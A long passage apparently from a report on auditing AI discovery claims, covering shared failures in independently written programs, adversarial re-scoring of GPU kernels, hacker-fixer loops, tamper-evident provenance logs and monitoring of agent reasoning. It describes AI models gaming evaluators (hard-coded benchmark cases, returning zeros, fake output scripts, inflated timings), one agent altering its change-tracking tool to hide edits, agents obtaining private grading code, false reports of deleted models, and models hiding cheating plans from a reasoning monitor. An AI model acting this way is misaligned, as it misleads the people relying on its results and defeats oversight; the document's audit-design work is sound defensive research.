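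An IEEE journal accepted the updated assessment in December 2025, after two rounds of peer review. The assessment reports that, as of November 2025, there was no known published outside reproduction of the Nature paper's claims, while other researchers had reproduced the assessment's annealing results. The evidence is now fairly strong that the public release of AlphaChip does not beat well-tuned annealing on public designs. Whether AlphaChip beat Google's engineers on Google's own chips in 2021 remains open. More runs on public designs cannot settle that question, because outsiders would need the original test blocks and the competing layouts.

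The runs are hard to repeat even with the same code. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip could learn successfully in one run and fail in another on the same machine, with the same design and random seed. A single failed rerun of such a system is therefore weak evidence against the original result.

### Why separately written programs share mistakes

Agreement between an auditor's new evaluator and the original is reassuring only if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, which would let a safety system run several and act on the majority result.

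In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

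Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0° and 0.1° agree to five decimal places, so a program that rounds can treat different angles as equal. In another case, students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case.

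Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry, not to the specification. The shared faults they analysed involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers did not prevent them. The experiment covered only one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations assuming independence can greatly overstate the value of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless.

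AI systems have the same problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 69 programs that coding agents from five companies wrote from the original specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) compares the numbers of joint failures.

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
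| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' Pascal programs failed together about 71 times as often as independent programs would have, while the students' programs did so about ten times as often. The observed totals are almost the same in all three languages. This suggests that a few misunderstandings caused most of the joint failures, and that asking an agent to rebuild an evaluator in another language does not make the new version independent.

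### How much a second check adds

Mistakes shared by the original evaluator and its reimplementation can let exploits pass an audit. Suppose outsiders audit 1,000 announced results, of which 300 are exploits and 700 are sound. A check that catches 90% of the exploits and raises no false alarms passes 30 exploits along with the 700 sound results, so 4.1% of the results that pass (30 of 730) are exploits.

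A second check that is fully independent of the first catches 90% of the remaining 30 exploits and leaves three. That is 0.4% of the 703 results that now pass. If the second check shares some of the first one's blind spots and catches only half of the 30, it leaves 15, or 2.1% of passing results. If it shares all of those blind spots, the figure stays at 4.1% however many times the auditor repeats the check.

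In the middle case, the second check might still catch 90% of exploits when tested alone. Its weakness appears only on the exploits that the first check missed. If each further check also caught half of what remained, the auditor would need four such checks to do better than one independent check.

If the first check also rejected 5% of sound results, it would reject 35 of them along with the 270 exploits, and about one in nine rejections would be wrong. The false alarm rate could easily be higher when the check involves rebuilding a complicated method, as in the chip dispute.

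Suppose a discovery system uses a language model to write its evaluator, and the auditor asks the same model to write another from the published claim. The model is likely to misread the claim in the same way both times, because it learned from the same data. Starting a new conversation hides the original code but does not change what the model has learned. Using a model from another company may help, but the 69 programs came from five companies and still failed together far too often. The totals do not show how much worse the problem would be for two programs from the same model.

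A different kind of check is usually better than a second check of the same kind. For example, a calculation of the fastest speed a GPU's memory allows has little in common with a timing program, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Computing with exact fractions avoids the rounding errors of an ordinary evaluator. A specialist can also write the definitions by hand and leave only the routine code to the model. Zhou's counterexample to Connes's conjecture is useful support for OpenAI's result, even though an OpenAI model did much of the work, because Zhou used a different construction and checked it himself.

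Auditors could also measure the overlap by mixing 200 known exploits with sound results, running the first check, and giving the second check only the exploits that got through. If the first catches 90%, 20 remain. A second check that catches about 18 of these adds nearly as much as an independent one would, while one that catches 10 is closer to the 2.1% case. The estimate will probably be too optimistic, because auditors can plant only known exploits.

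## Adversarial re-scoring

An evaluator rebuilt from scratch can still pass an exploit if it runs the original test cases. In adversarial re-scoring, the auditor scores the finished result again on new cases designed to break the suspected exploit. The method works best for programs such as kernels and cache rules, because the auditor can run them on as many new inputs as needed.

### From a suspicion to a test

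A vague suspicion that a score is too high can't be tested, so the auditor first has to guess how the program could have earned the score without doing the work. The auditor then has to find a change that would stop the trick from working but leave a real improvement intact.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit of a KernelBench task that applies ReLU to a 4,096 × 393,216 array of random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns its input unchanged if the array has exactly those dimensions. The test contained no negative numbers, so the output was correct and the evaluator reported a 374-fold speed-up.

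An auditor who tried a different array size would have found nothing wrong, because the program runs a real ReLU kernel for every other size. Testing negative numbers at the original size exposes the trick.

Other suspicions call for other changes. A sound program can react to most of them too, so a lower score doesn't prove an exploit.

| What the auditor changes | What this can expose | Why a sound result may change too |
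|---|---|---|
| Problem size | Code that is fast or correct only at the tested sizes | Other sizes may already run at the hardware's limit |
| Sign, scale or distribution of the inputs | Skipped work that made no difference on the test data | Larger numbers bring larger rounding errors |
| Random seed | Stored answers or a lucky run | Scores vary from run to run |
| Number format | Gains that come only from coarser rounding | Arithmetic and memory traffic take up different shares of the time |
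| Contents of unused memory | Old answers that the program picks up instead of computing its own | The program may rely on memory that starts as zeros |
| Details that should not matter, such as file names or the order of the cases | Code that checks whether it is running in the test | The order can affect what is already in the cache |

Changing the number format alone can turn a slowdown into a speedup. Zhang and colleagues describe one kernel design that ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed in one format and 1.70 times in another. The design reduces memory traffic, which matters more in the second format because the matrix multiplication takes about half as long.

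The auditor can guard against such misreadings by running a program known to be sound through the same changed tests, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their handwritten kernel. Changing one thing at a time also helps.

Some exploits are visible only when the components of a score are examined separately. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes a search for cosmology algorithms whose score averaged accuracy over length scales, all with equal weight. The search sacrificed much of the accuracy at large scales for slight gains at small ones. The resulting algorithms scored well but were scientifically useless, because the signal of interest lies mainly at large scales. Changing the metric largely solved the problem. An auditor could have found the exploit by asking for the accuracy at each scale.

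### Sixteen wins that failed on a hidden configuration

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measures how often an ordinary search produces programs that work well only in the test. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote Apple GPU kernels for two suites, one of 10 scientific computing tasks and one of 12 cryptography tasks. Nobody told the models to cheat, and the task descriptions asked for kernels that work with any valid settings.

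The search lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far and its results on a few test configurations. A configuration is a combination of settings, such as the array size or the prime number used in the arithmetic. The model then proposed a new kernel, which replaced the old one only if it was correct and scored higher. For each task, Gallego held back one more configuration and ran the final kernel on it once, after the search.

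In 53 of 65 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the test configurations. On the hidden configuration, 16 of those 53 (30%) gave wrong output or were less than 5% faster. Gallego identified four ways a win can be false, plus a harmless one. The speed-ups in this table are examples.

| What happened | Wins that failed | Speed-up in the test | Speed-up on the hidden configuration |
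|---|---|---|---|
| The search sped up only the code that the tested settings use | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Code that the tests never ran contained an error | 2 | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| The kernel had special code for a hidden configuration that had leaked | None (4 passed) | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| The method suited only the statistics of the test data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Harmless: the hidden configuration left no room for improvement | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

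The first row's example is a kernel by Opus for one step of a cryptographic proof. The step multiplies together values from d tables, and d was 2 in every test configuration. In outline, the kernel reads:

```
if (d == 2u) {
    // hand-tuned code for the tested case
} else {
    // general code that the search never timed
}
```

The model's notes referred to d = 2 as "the benchmark case". The hidden configuration had d = 3, so the kernel ran its general code, which was 10% slower than the starting program. The task description prohibited hard-coding settings such as d, and the kernel complied with this rule by reading d from memory and then comparing it with 2.

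The tests missed an error in a Gemini kernel because they used only one of the two primes it could calculate with. For the other prime, the kernel used a constant of about nine billion that was off by 5, so its output was wrong. GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task used the correct constant and was still 27 times as fast as the starting program on that prime.

The kernel that suited only the test data did not refer to the tested settings. It sorted points into buckets, and the test data spread the points evenly. The hidden data sent about 38% of them to a single bucket, which created a queue and eliminated the gain.

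The scoring code worked correctly in all of these cases, so they are all overfitting in the broad sense. Gallego uses narrower labels and counts 11 of the 16 failures as gamed, three as overfit and two as benign. In the gamed cases, the kernel's behaviour depended on which configuration it was running. In one benign case, the starting program and the new kernel had both reached the memory's speed limit at the hidden size, so the new kernel could not run faster than the starting program.

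The split is less certain than the total. An AI model assigned the grades, and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI grader, which did not see the first one's grades, agreed with it on 15 of 21 cases, and on 18 of 21 when judging only whether the kernel was gamed or benign.

### What reading the code misses

Searching a kernel for code that checks for the tested settings takes seconds, and Gallego recommends doing it first. But one of the kernels that failed worst contained no such check. Opus had rewritten a routine to use small lookup tables, which doubled the speed in the tested mode, where each thread ran three copies of the routine. The hidden mode needed 15 copies, so the tables no longer fitted in the GPU's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at about a third of the starting program's speed.

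This limits any defence that relies on inspection. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a discovery system in which a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the evaluator. Candidates that this agent judges to be exploiting the evaluator cannot become parents. That should stop an obvious exploit from spreading, but an agent that only reads code could easily approve the lookup tables.

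If the claim is about speed, the hidden test has to measure speed. All nine kernels in the first row of the table gave correct output on the hidden configuration, but eight of them were slower than the starting program, and a hidden test that checked only correctness would also have missed them.

Gallego used a single type of chip and ran each model once per task, so the 30% is a rough figure. He repeated three of the Opus runs. One again produced a sound kernel, and another did not reproduce its earlier win. The third repeated the d = 2 task. Its new kernel had no special code for d = 2 but still fell to 0.89 times the starting speed on the hidden configuration. That configuration changed both d and the prime, so Gallego could not identify the cause from this result alone. Varying them separately showed that this time the search had sped up the arithmetic for only one prime.

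### Why hidden cases must be hard to guess

Three of the cryptography task descriptions accidentally named the hidden configuration. Four kernels contained code written specifically for that configuration and passed the hidden test, so the 30% failure rate does not include them.

Gallego then ran the three tasks again with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once without the leaked details. Code written for the leaked configuration appeared in four of the nine runs with the original descriptions and disappeared from all four when he removed the details. On one task, GPT-5.5's result on the hidden configuration dropped from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times. The overall pass rate hardly changed, from seven of nine kernels to eight, because on the other two tasks the kernels did well without the special code.

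Removing a leak is not enough if the model can guess the leaked information. In another task, GPT-5.5 was not given the details of the hidden configuration but still wrote code for its 32-byte width, because a public cryptographic standard uses that width. The kernel was fast at every width, so the result was genuine, but the hidden test could not have exposed a kernel that was fast only at well-known widths.

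A hidden test value is harder to anticipate when there are many plausible values. Only a handful of primes are standard for some of these tasks, and a kernel can have a branch for each. If the auditor draws an array size at random from 100,000 possibilities, a kernel with special code for five sizes has a 1 in 20,000 chance of covering the right one. Two of Gallego's hidden tests worked because the models had written code for sizes such as 256 and 1,024, which are powers of two, and the hidden sizes were 192 and 1,536.

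Testing on random sizes does not catch every trick, so the auditor also has to vary the data. A condition such as "smaller than 1,000" covers many sizes at once, and a method that assumes evenly spread data needs no size condition.

The cases must also be inaccessible to the system, since OpenAI agents retrieved private grading code from the company's computers in July 2026.

### Re-scoring seven models on KernelBench

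Zhang and colleagues made two main changes to KernelBench. The first was a stronger baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices faster in a mode called TF32, which rounds more coarsely. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but the standard benchmark leaves it off, so a kernel could look fast just by using it.

The second change was to test each kernel on four versions of the input: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel had to give correct output on all four. The team still measured speed only on the original numbers.

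Seven language models each wrote five kernels per task, and only the fastest correct one counted. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules and 0.88 times under the new ones. The other six averaged between 0.47 and 0.80 times under the new rules. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, mostly simple operations where one kernel can replace several passes through memory.

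Most of the drop came from changing the baseline. On tasks that chain several operations together, turning on TF32 in the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it only to 0.85. The new inputs mattered more for single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 and the baseline change then lowered it to 0.90. The overall fall from 1.43 to 0.88 is therefore not a measure of cheating.

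Some kernels failed on the new inputs because of ordinary bugs rather than exploits. One calculated variance by subtracting two large, nearly equal quantities, which loses precision. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but rose to 0.236 when those inputs were multiplied by 3.

The correct answer to three tasks is always zero, a flaw that changing the input could not expose. GPT-5.5 exploited this by returning zeros, for a speed-up of up to 235 times. To find such tasks, the team ran every PyTorch program with three random seeds on each version of the input and looked for output that never changed. They excluded the three tasks from the results.

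### The 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch

After these changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately read each kernel's code. Both models flagged six kernels. The researchers examined these themselves and concluded that four were exploits and two were false alarms.

One of the four shows how random data can hide a mistake. The task was to compute the average loss for a table of predictions with one target per column, but the kernel used one target per row. With more than a billion random predictions, the two averages are almost the same in all four input versions. A table with a pattern would have exposed the mistake. Suppose two rows each contain the predictions 0 and 1, and the targets are −1 and 1. The loss for each entry is 1 minus the product of the prediction and the target, with negative values set to zero.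 The correct average is 0.5, but the kernel's method gives 1.

Another of the four is debatable because its 4.3-fold speed-up depends on the test data. The kernel multiplies a long row of numbers together one by one, recording the running product, and stops once the product is too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. With random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens within about 150 of the 32,768 steps. The remaining products would also be zero, so the output is correct unless a later entry is infinite or undefined. But with numbers close to 1, the kernel could not stop early, and Zhang and colleagues did not time it on such data.

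More than four kernels are probably faulty. Claude alone flagged eight others, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications whose output happened to fall within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over unusual inputs such as undefined numbers.

For the four exploits, the researchers removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompt and had the models write new kernels. None of the new kernels used the same trick. They tried this only on those four tasks because someone has to write a suitable description for each one by hand.

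### The hacker–fixer loop

An auditor can also look for exploits before anyone runs a search. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common exploits are. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which AI agents work at the command line, and asked three leading models to pass each evaluator without doing the task. The models saw the task description but not the evaluator's code. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%).

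In one of these tasks, agents had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. One agent replaced the resolution-reporting program with a script that printed the three expected lines. Others passed it with fake software packages or a dummy process, so blocking one trick would not have stopped the others.

The researchers then built a loop of three AI agents to repair such evaluators:

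1. The solver tries the task honestly, up to four times. If it never succeeds, the task is left out, because nobody could tell whether a repair had made honest success impossible.
2. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the evaluator without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop stops.
3. The fixer studies the successful exploit and changes the evaluator to block it.
4. The solver tries the task again. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop undoes the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.
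5. The hacker attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

The hacker could read the evaluator's code, which made a large difference. On one KernelBench task, it found the PyTorch program in memory and made that program do extra work before each timing, so its own kernel seemed 93,862 times as fast. A stronger model without access to the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts. The fixers shared their repairs between tasks that use the same evaluator.

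The researchers tested the repaired evaluators with models stronger than the ones in the loop. This table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal Bench before | Terminal Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

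Zhong and colleagues counted an attack on KernelBench as successful only if it earned a reported speed-up of at least 12x, so an exploit that earned 3x would not appear in their table. They also tested the repaired evaluator on only one task, though the other tasks use the same scoring code.

The 98% pass rate for honest solutions also required an extra repair. To save time on KernelBench, the team had replaced the solver with a single known solution. That solution never uses PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked that function. The loop's final evaluator rejected every honest solution. The researchers then had the fixer relax two defences, which restored the pass rate without allowing the attacks to succeed again.

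The loop helped less on Terminal Bench, whose tasks are more varied. With three attempts per task and no hints, the attacker still got past the evaluator at least once on 30% of the tasks, down from 56%. A discovery system makes far more than three attempts. Some of these evaluators can't be repaired. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment this leaves the same traces as just deleting the file.

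### Gains that shrank on test data

A search's reported gains can also be too large when nobody has found an exploit. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the best one reduced the weighted error on test data from 3.53% to 2.53%.

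The gain was real but smaller than the search scores had suggested. The researchers think much of the early progress came from luck, because some random seeds happen to do well on the measure AlphaEvolve was optimising. They reduced the problem by running each design with several seeds. Luck may not explain the whole difference, since the final test weighted the errors differently and the team had retrained the probes on other data.

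The average also hides a loss on known jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. The new probe missed 11.3% of them, up from 2.4% for the original, even though it missed only 5% of attacks buried in very long prompts, down from 88%. Jailbreaks were not part of the score during the search. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimise, and auditors should report these separately when they re-score a result.

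In another project, AlphaEvolve searched for better methods of writing jailbreaks. Some early methods produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a success. The researchers changed the evaluator to count a missing reply as a failure. An auditor can test for this kind of exploit by checking how an evaluator scores a crash, a timeout and an empty answer.

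### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

Each result from a hidden test reveals something about its cases, even if the result is only "better" or "worse". Suppose a test has 48 cases that fall at random into 12 equally common types, and a program can be adjusted to do better on one type and equally worse on another. By chance, the test will contain more cases of some types than of others. If the types are split into six pairs, one comparison per pair reveals which of the two has more cases in the test. A program that favours those types is no better in general, but in Gallego's simulation its score rose by about 14 points out of 100.

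Gallego also gives a limit on how much a score can overstate true performance. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cases are a random sample, then with probability 1 − β the overstatement is at most

√(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1 ÷ β)) ÷ 2N)

where N is the number of cases and k is the number of yes-or-no answers that the search has received. To keep this below 0.1 with 95% confidence, a test needs about 530 cases after ten answers and about 3,650 after 100. With only three cases, as in each of Gallego's tasks, the limit after ten answers is 1.33, which is more than the whole scale and therefore guarantees nothing. An exact score gives away far more than one yes-or-no answer.

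The safest approach is to use the final cases once, after the search has ended, and to report only a pass or a fail. If the developers revise the program and submit it again, the auditor needs new cases, because the first verdict has influenced the revision.

Publishing the tests has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers or models could anticipate their four fixed input changes. They suggest having a language model read each kernel, identify what the kernel seems to assume, and write inputs that violate that assumption, so that the tests differ from one kernel to the next.

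### When a strict test rejects good work

A stricter test can reject sound results. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the allowed error from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Many of the rejected kernels add up a very large number of values in a different order from PyTorch, which legitimately changes the rounding. The rejected kernels also tended to be slow, so removing them raised GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 0.90 to 1.25. Under the looser limit, however, an array of zeros would still pass all four input versions of the softmax task that Agarwal and colleagues investigated.

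One Terminal Bench task in the hacker–fixer loop asked agents to debug a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared intermediate calculations with those of a reference solution. The test blocked agents that faked a success message, but it also rejected honest solutions that improved the model in a different way.

Specialised code is the hardest case, and the two kernel studies treat it differently. The two false alarms among the 453 kernels were programs that fixed the number of steps in a loop, at 64 and 128, to match the dimensions in the task. Zhang and colleagues accept this as normal practice, because a fixed number lets the compiler produce faster code, and they deliberately kept the array sizes the same in their hidden tests. Gallego counts code written for particular sizes as gaming if the kernel does badly at other sizes.

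Both positions make sense for their own tasks, because KernelBench gives the model exact dimensions, while Gallego's task descriptions asked for kernels that work with any valid settings. The auditor therefore has to establish what the developers claimed before choosing the hidden cases. The kernel that was eight times as fast for d = 2 is useful to someone who only needs d = 2. A test with d = 3 would refute the claim that it is faster for every d, but not a claim limited to d = 2.

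## Provenance logs

A provenance log is a tamper-evident record of how a system produced a result. An auditor needs one to find out whether a kernel was the system's first attempt or the best of 5,000, and whether the system had found the test settings in a file. A hidden test can't show either of these, though it can show that the kernel is fast only for d = 2.

Claims about how a result was found need a log more than claims about the result itself. Anyone can check the arrangement of 593 spheres without knowing who or what placed them. But if a company says that its system worked without human help, or had never seen a rival's work, the result provides almost no evidence either way.

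### What to record

The log has to let an outsider follow the search from the first prompt to the announcement.

| Entry | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Problem statement | Whether the claim changed after the results came in |
| Model and evaluator versions | Which scores are comparable, and which came from an evaluator with a known bug |
| Prompts | How many hints the system received |
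| Tool calls and their output | Whether a command changed the evaluator or searched for hidden answers |
| Files and web pages read | Where an idea may have come from |
| Every scored candidate | How much the winning score owes to selection |
| Human interventions | How far the system worked on its own |
| Stopping rule, written before the run | Whether the researchers simply stopped at a lucky moment |

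Seeing the full list of candidates can change how good a result looks. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and ran each model eight times on each task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% on average, but 68.3% when only its best attempt at each task was counted. Someone who saw only the best attempts would not know that selecting them had added almost 14 points.

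The program that runs the search should write the log, and the agents should be unable to edit it. One model in the same study, Inkling, altered the tool that collected its changes so that the tool would miss edits outside the permitted folders, and later undid the alteration. A log that relied on that tool could have missed those edits, and the final files would not have shown that Inkling had changed the tool.

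### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number that serves as the text's fingerprint. In a hash chain, the logging program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so a change to one entry changes all the later fingerprints.

For example, a toy rule starts with a fingerprint of 100. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new score and keeps the last three digits.

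| Entry | Score | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 95 to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate A, evaluator version 1 | 61 | 761 | 761 |
| 2. Candidate B, evaluator version 1 | 95 | 422 | 392 |
| 3. Candidate B, evaluator version 2 | 70 | 024 | 814 |

Candidate B scored 95 because of a bug, which the researchers fixed in version 2. If somebody later changes the 95 to 65 to hide this, the last fingerprint becomes 814 instead of 024.

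A forger could easily beat the toy rule by also changing the last score to 280, which would restore the fingerprint 024. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which computes a number with 256 binary digits from the whole text of an entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

The log's owner could still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To prevent this, the owner regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a timestamping service or a journal, who records the date. If the outsider received 024 on 5 September, the owner can't later present a log that ends in 814 as the original. The owner can do this long before publishing anything, because the fingerprint doesn't reveal what the log contains. The owner can still rewrite anything added since the last fingerprint was sent, so sending them often is better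 than sending one at the end of a run, which leaves the whole run open to rewriting until then.

The chain and the timestamps together prove only that nobody has altered the record since the deposit. The record could already have been false when the program wrote it, as the score of 95 was in the example.

They don't prove the record is complete either. A company could run a search ten times, keep a valid chain for each run and publish only one. Registering every run with the outsider before it starts would make this harder. An auditor can also compare the log with records someone else keeps, such as the bill for computing time. If a company paid for 130 billion tokens (the pieces of words a language model produces) and its log accounts for 20 billion, most of the work is missing from the log.

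A timestamp also gives only the latest date a text could have been written. A text stamped 5 September could be a year older. If the age matters, the entry can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices.

### What the commands show

Cole and colleagues looked for cheating in the logs of all 2,912 attempts, which came from 14 models. They counted an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out an action whose purpose is clear from the commands themselves, such as returning stored answers based on the name of the requested part. They also counted exploits that failed or that the agent reversed.

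They found attempts in 38 logs, or 1.3%. Some would have been invisible in the finished work. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to recreate hidden answers by running through the random seeds that might have generated them. It failed, so its submission contained no recovered answers, but if it had succeeded, the submission might simply have looked very good.

Other attempts also left traces in the submission. In ten cases, agents had to write a program that turns unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional parts, but their programs returned stored copies of the public examples. Cole and colleagues call these ten the least clear-cut. Without them, the count falls to 28.

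Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because a separate program did the final scoring with its own clean copy of the checking code. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit. Setting those scores to zero lowered any model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the rankings.

The team left eleven borderline cases out of its count, such as those in which agents had measured their progress with an edited copy of a checker. It published these cases and the counted ones, with step numbers, so readers who prefer a looser rule can make their own count.

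A strict rule makes sense for accusing an agent of cheating, but 1.3% is not an estimate of how many results are false, because an agent can exploit an evaluator without intending to. The rule would count the program that kept the whole memory and scored 95.6 only if its log contained a command showing the purpose of the edit. The rule also excludes overfitting, which is probably a large part of why submissions scored 18 points higher on the cases the agents could see than on the hidden ones.

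The logs were also far too long for people to read in full. Claude Fable 5.2 alone used about 44 billion tokens over its 208 attempts. Language models therefore read every log first, and people checked each finding that counted. The human check removes false accusations, but it can't catch exploits that the models missed.

### How well AI auditors read logs

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (October 2026) tested such readers on logs known to contain cheating. They asked agents to improve prediction models from published scientific benchmarks, in fields from astronomy to genomics.

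In a pilot with 12 tasks, each agent received the original paper, code and data and reported its own score. Gaming occurred on five tasks, in four forms:

- reporting the score on a favourable part of the test set
- using the test data to choose or tune a model
- changing the official metric or the evaluation script
- writing the answers into the program, copying old predictions, or hiding a failure by claiming that good models had been deleted by accident

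All of these can produce an ordinary-looking score. The researchers point out that none of them requires bad intent, because many scientific code repositories don't clearly define the metric or fix which data belong to the test set.

In the main experiment, four agents worked on 25 tasks without access to the test data. A separate agent scored the finished models, and another read the logs for signs of misconduct but flagged none of the runs. Three other auditing agents then re-read half of the runs from each of the four agents and didn't flag any either.

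An audit that finds no cheating could mean that nobody cheated or that the auditors missed it. To test the auditors, the researchers gave the pilot logs to auditors from three model families, and all three flagged every known case of cheating. People also agreed with the auditors on a sample of clean runs.

This was a very small test, because the known cases came from only five tasks. If we treat them as five independent cases, an auditor that catches 55% of cheating still has a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show a detection rate of at least 95% by the same standard, an auditor would have to catch 59 cases out of 59. The known cases may also be easier to catch than average, since somebody had already recognised them as cheating.

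The three auditors could also share blind spots, as the coding agents did when they misread the missile specification in the same way. Keeping the test data out of reach is therefore better evidence for these results than the clean audit, because an agent can't tune a model to cases it can't access.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but they can take a shortcut without mentioning it there. An auditor who reads only the reasoning, because it is much easier to follow than thousands of commands, may miss the shortcut.

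Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while another model checked its reasoning for plans to cheat on the tests. When they penalised the programming model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but often went on cheating. An auditor reading only the reasoning would have thought the training worked much better than it did. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

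An admission in a model's notes is more useful to an auditor than the absence of one. Opus's notes called d = 2 "the benchmark case," which helped to explain its kernel's results, but the kernel would have been just as slow for d = 3 even if Opus had written no notes. Cole and colleagues accept written reasoning as support for a finding but never require it, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

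The same caution applies to assigning credit. A reasoning record that contains an idea is good evidence that the model had it by then, but poor evidence of where it came from, as the complaints about OpenAI's August results showed.

### One record for a whole team

Many discovery systems now use teams of agents that exchange messages and build on one another's work. If each agent has its own log, an auditor can easily miss how an exploit spread.

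Suppose agent 12 finds that the evaluator accepts an empty file, and it messages the other agents about this. Agent 40 reads the message and submits a program that writes an empty file whenever a case is difficult. An auditor with only agent 40's log might take the empty files for an ordinary bug, while one with only agent 12's log would see a discovery that never affected agent 12's score.

A trick might spread even if the evaluator rejects it, because other agents may see the attempt and try a variation that passes. The joint record should therefore include rejected candidates and show which agents saw them.

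Agents may also reuse a trick on their next task, so the record should continue across tasks if the same agents are kept on.

In practice, this means one hash chain and one clock for the whole team, with every message listed under its sender and its readers.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it does not have to. A smooth outside force can set a resting fluid moving so that its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI also released a Lean formalization. The dispute is about how the company arrived at the proof.

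The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample, had announced a related result. They had shown that a smooth force can produce the same kind of breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. According to Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then adopted their method. The pair had worked with several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster wanted to know whether their private Codex material had played a part, but has said he does not know if it did.

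OpenAI gives its side in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find their Euler proof | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They finish checking it in Lean | Buckmaster |
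| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started | OpenAI |
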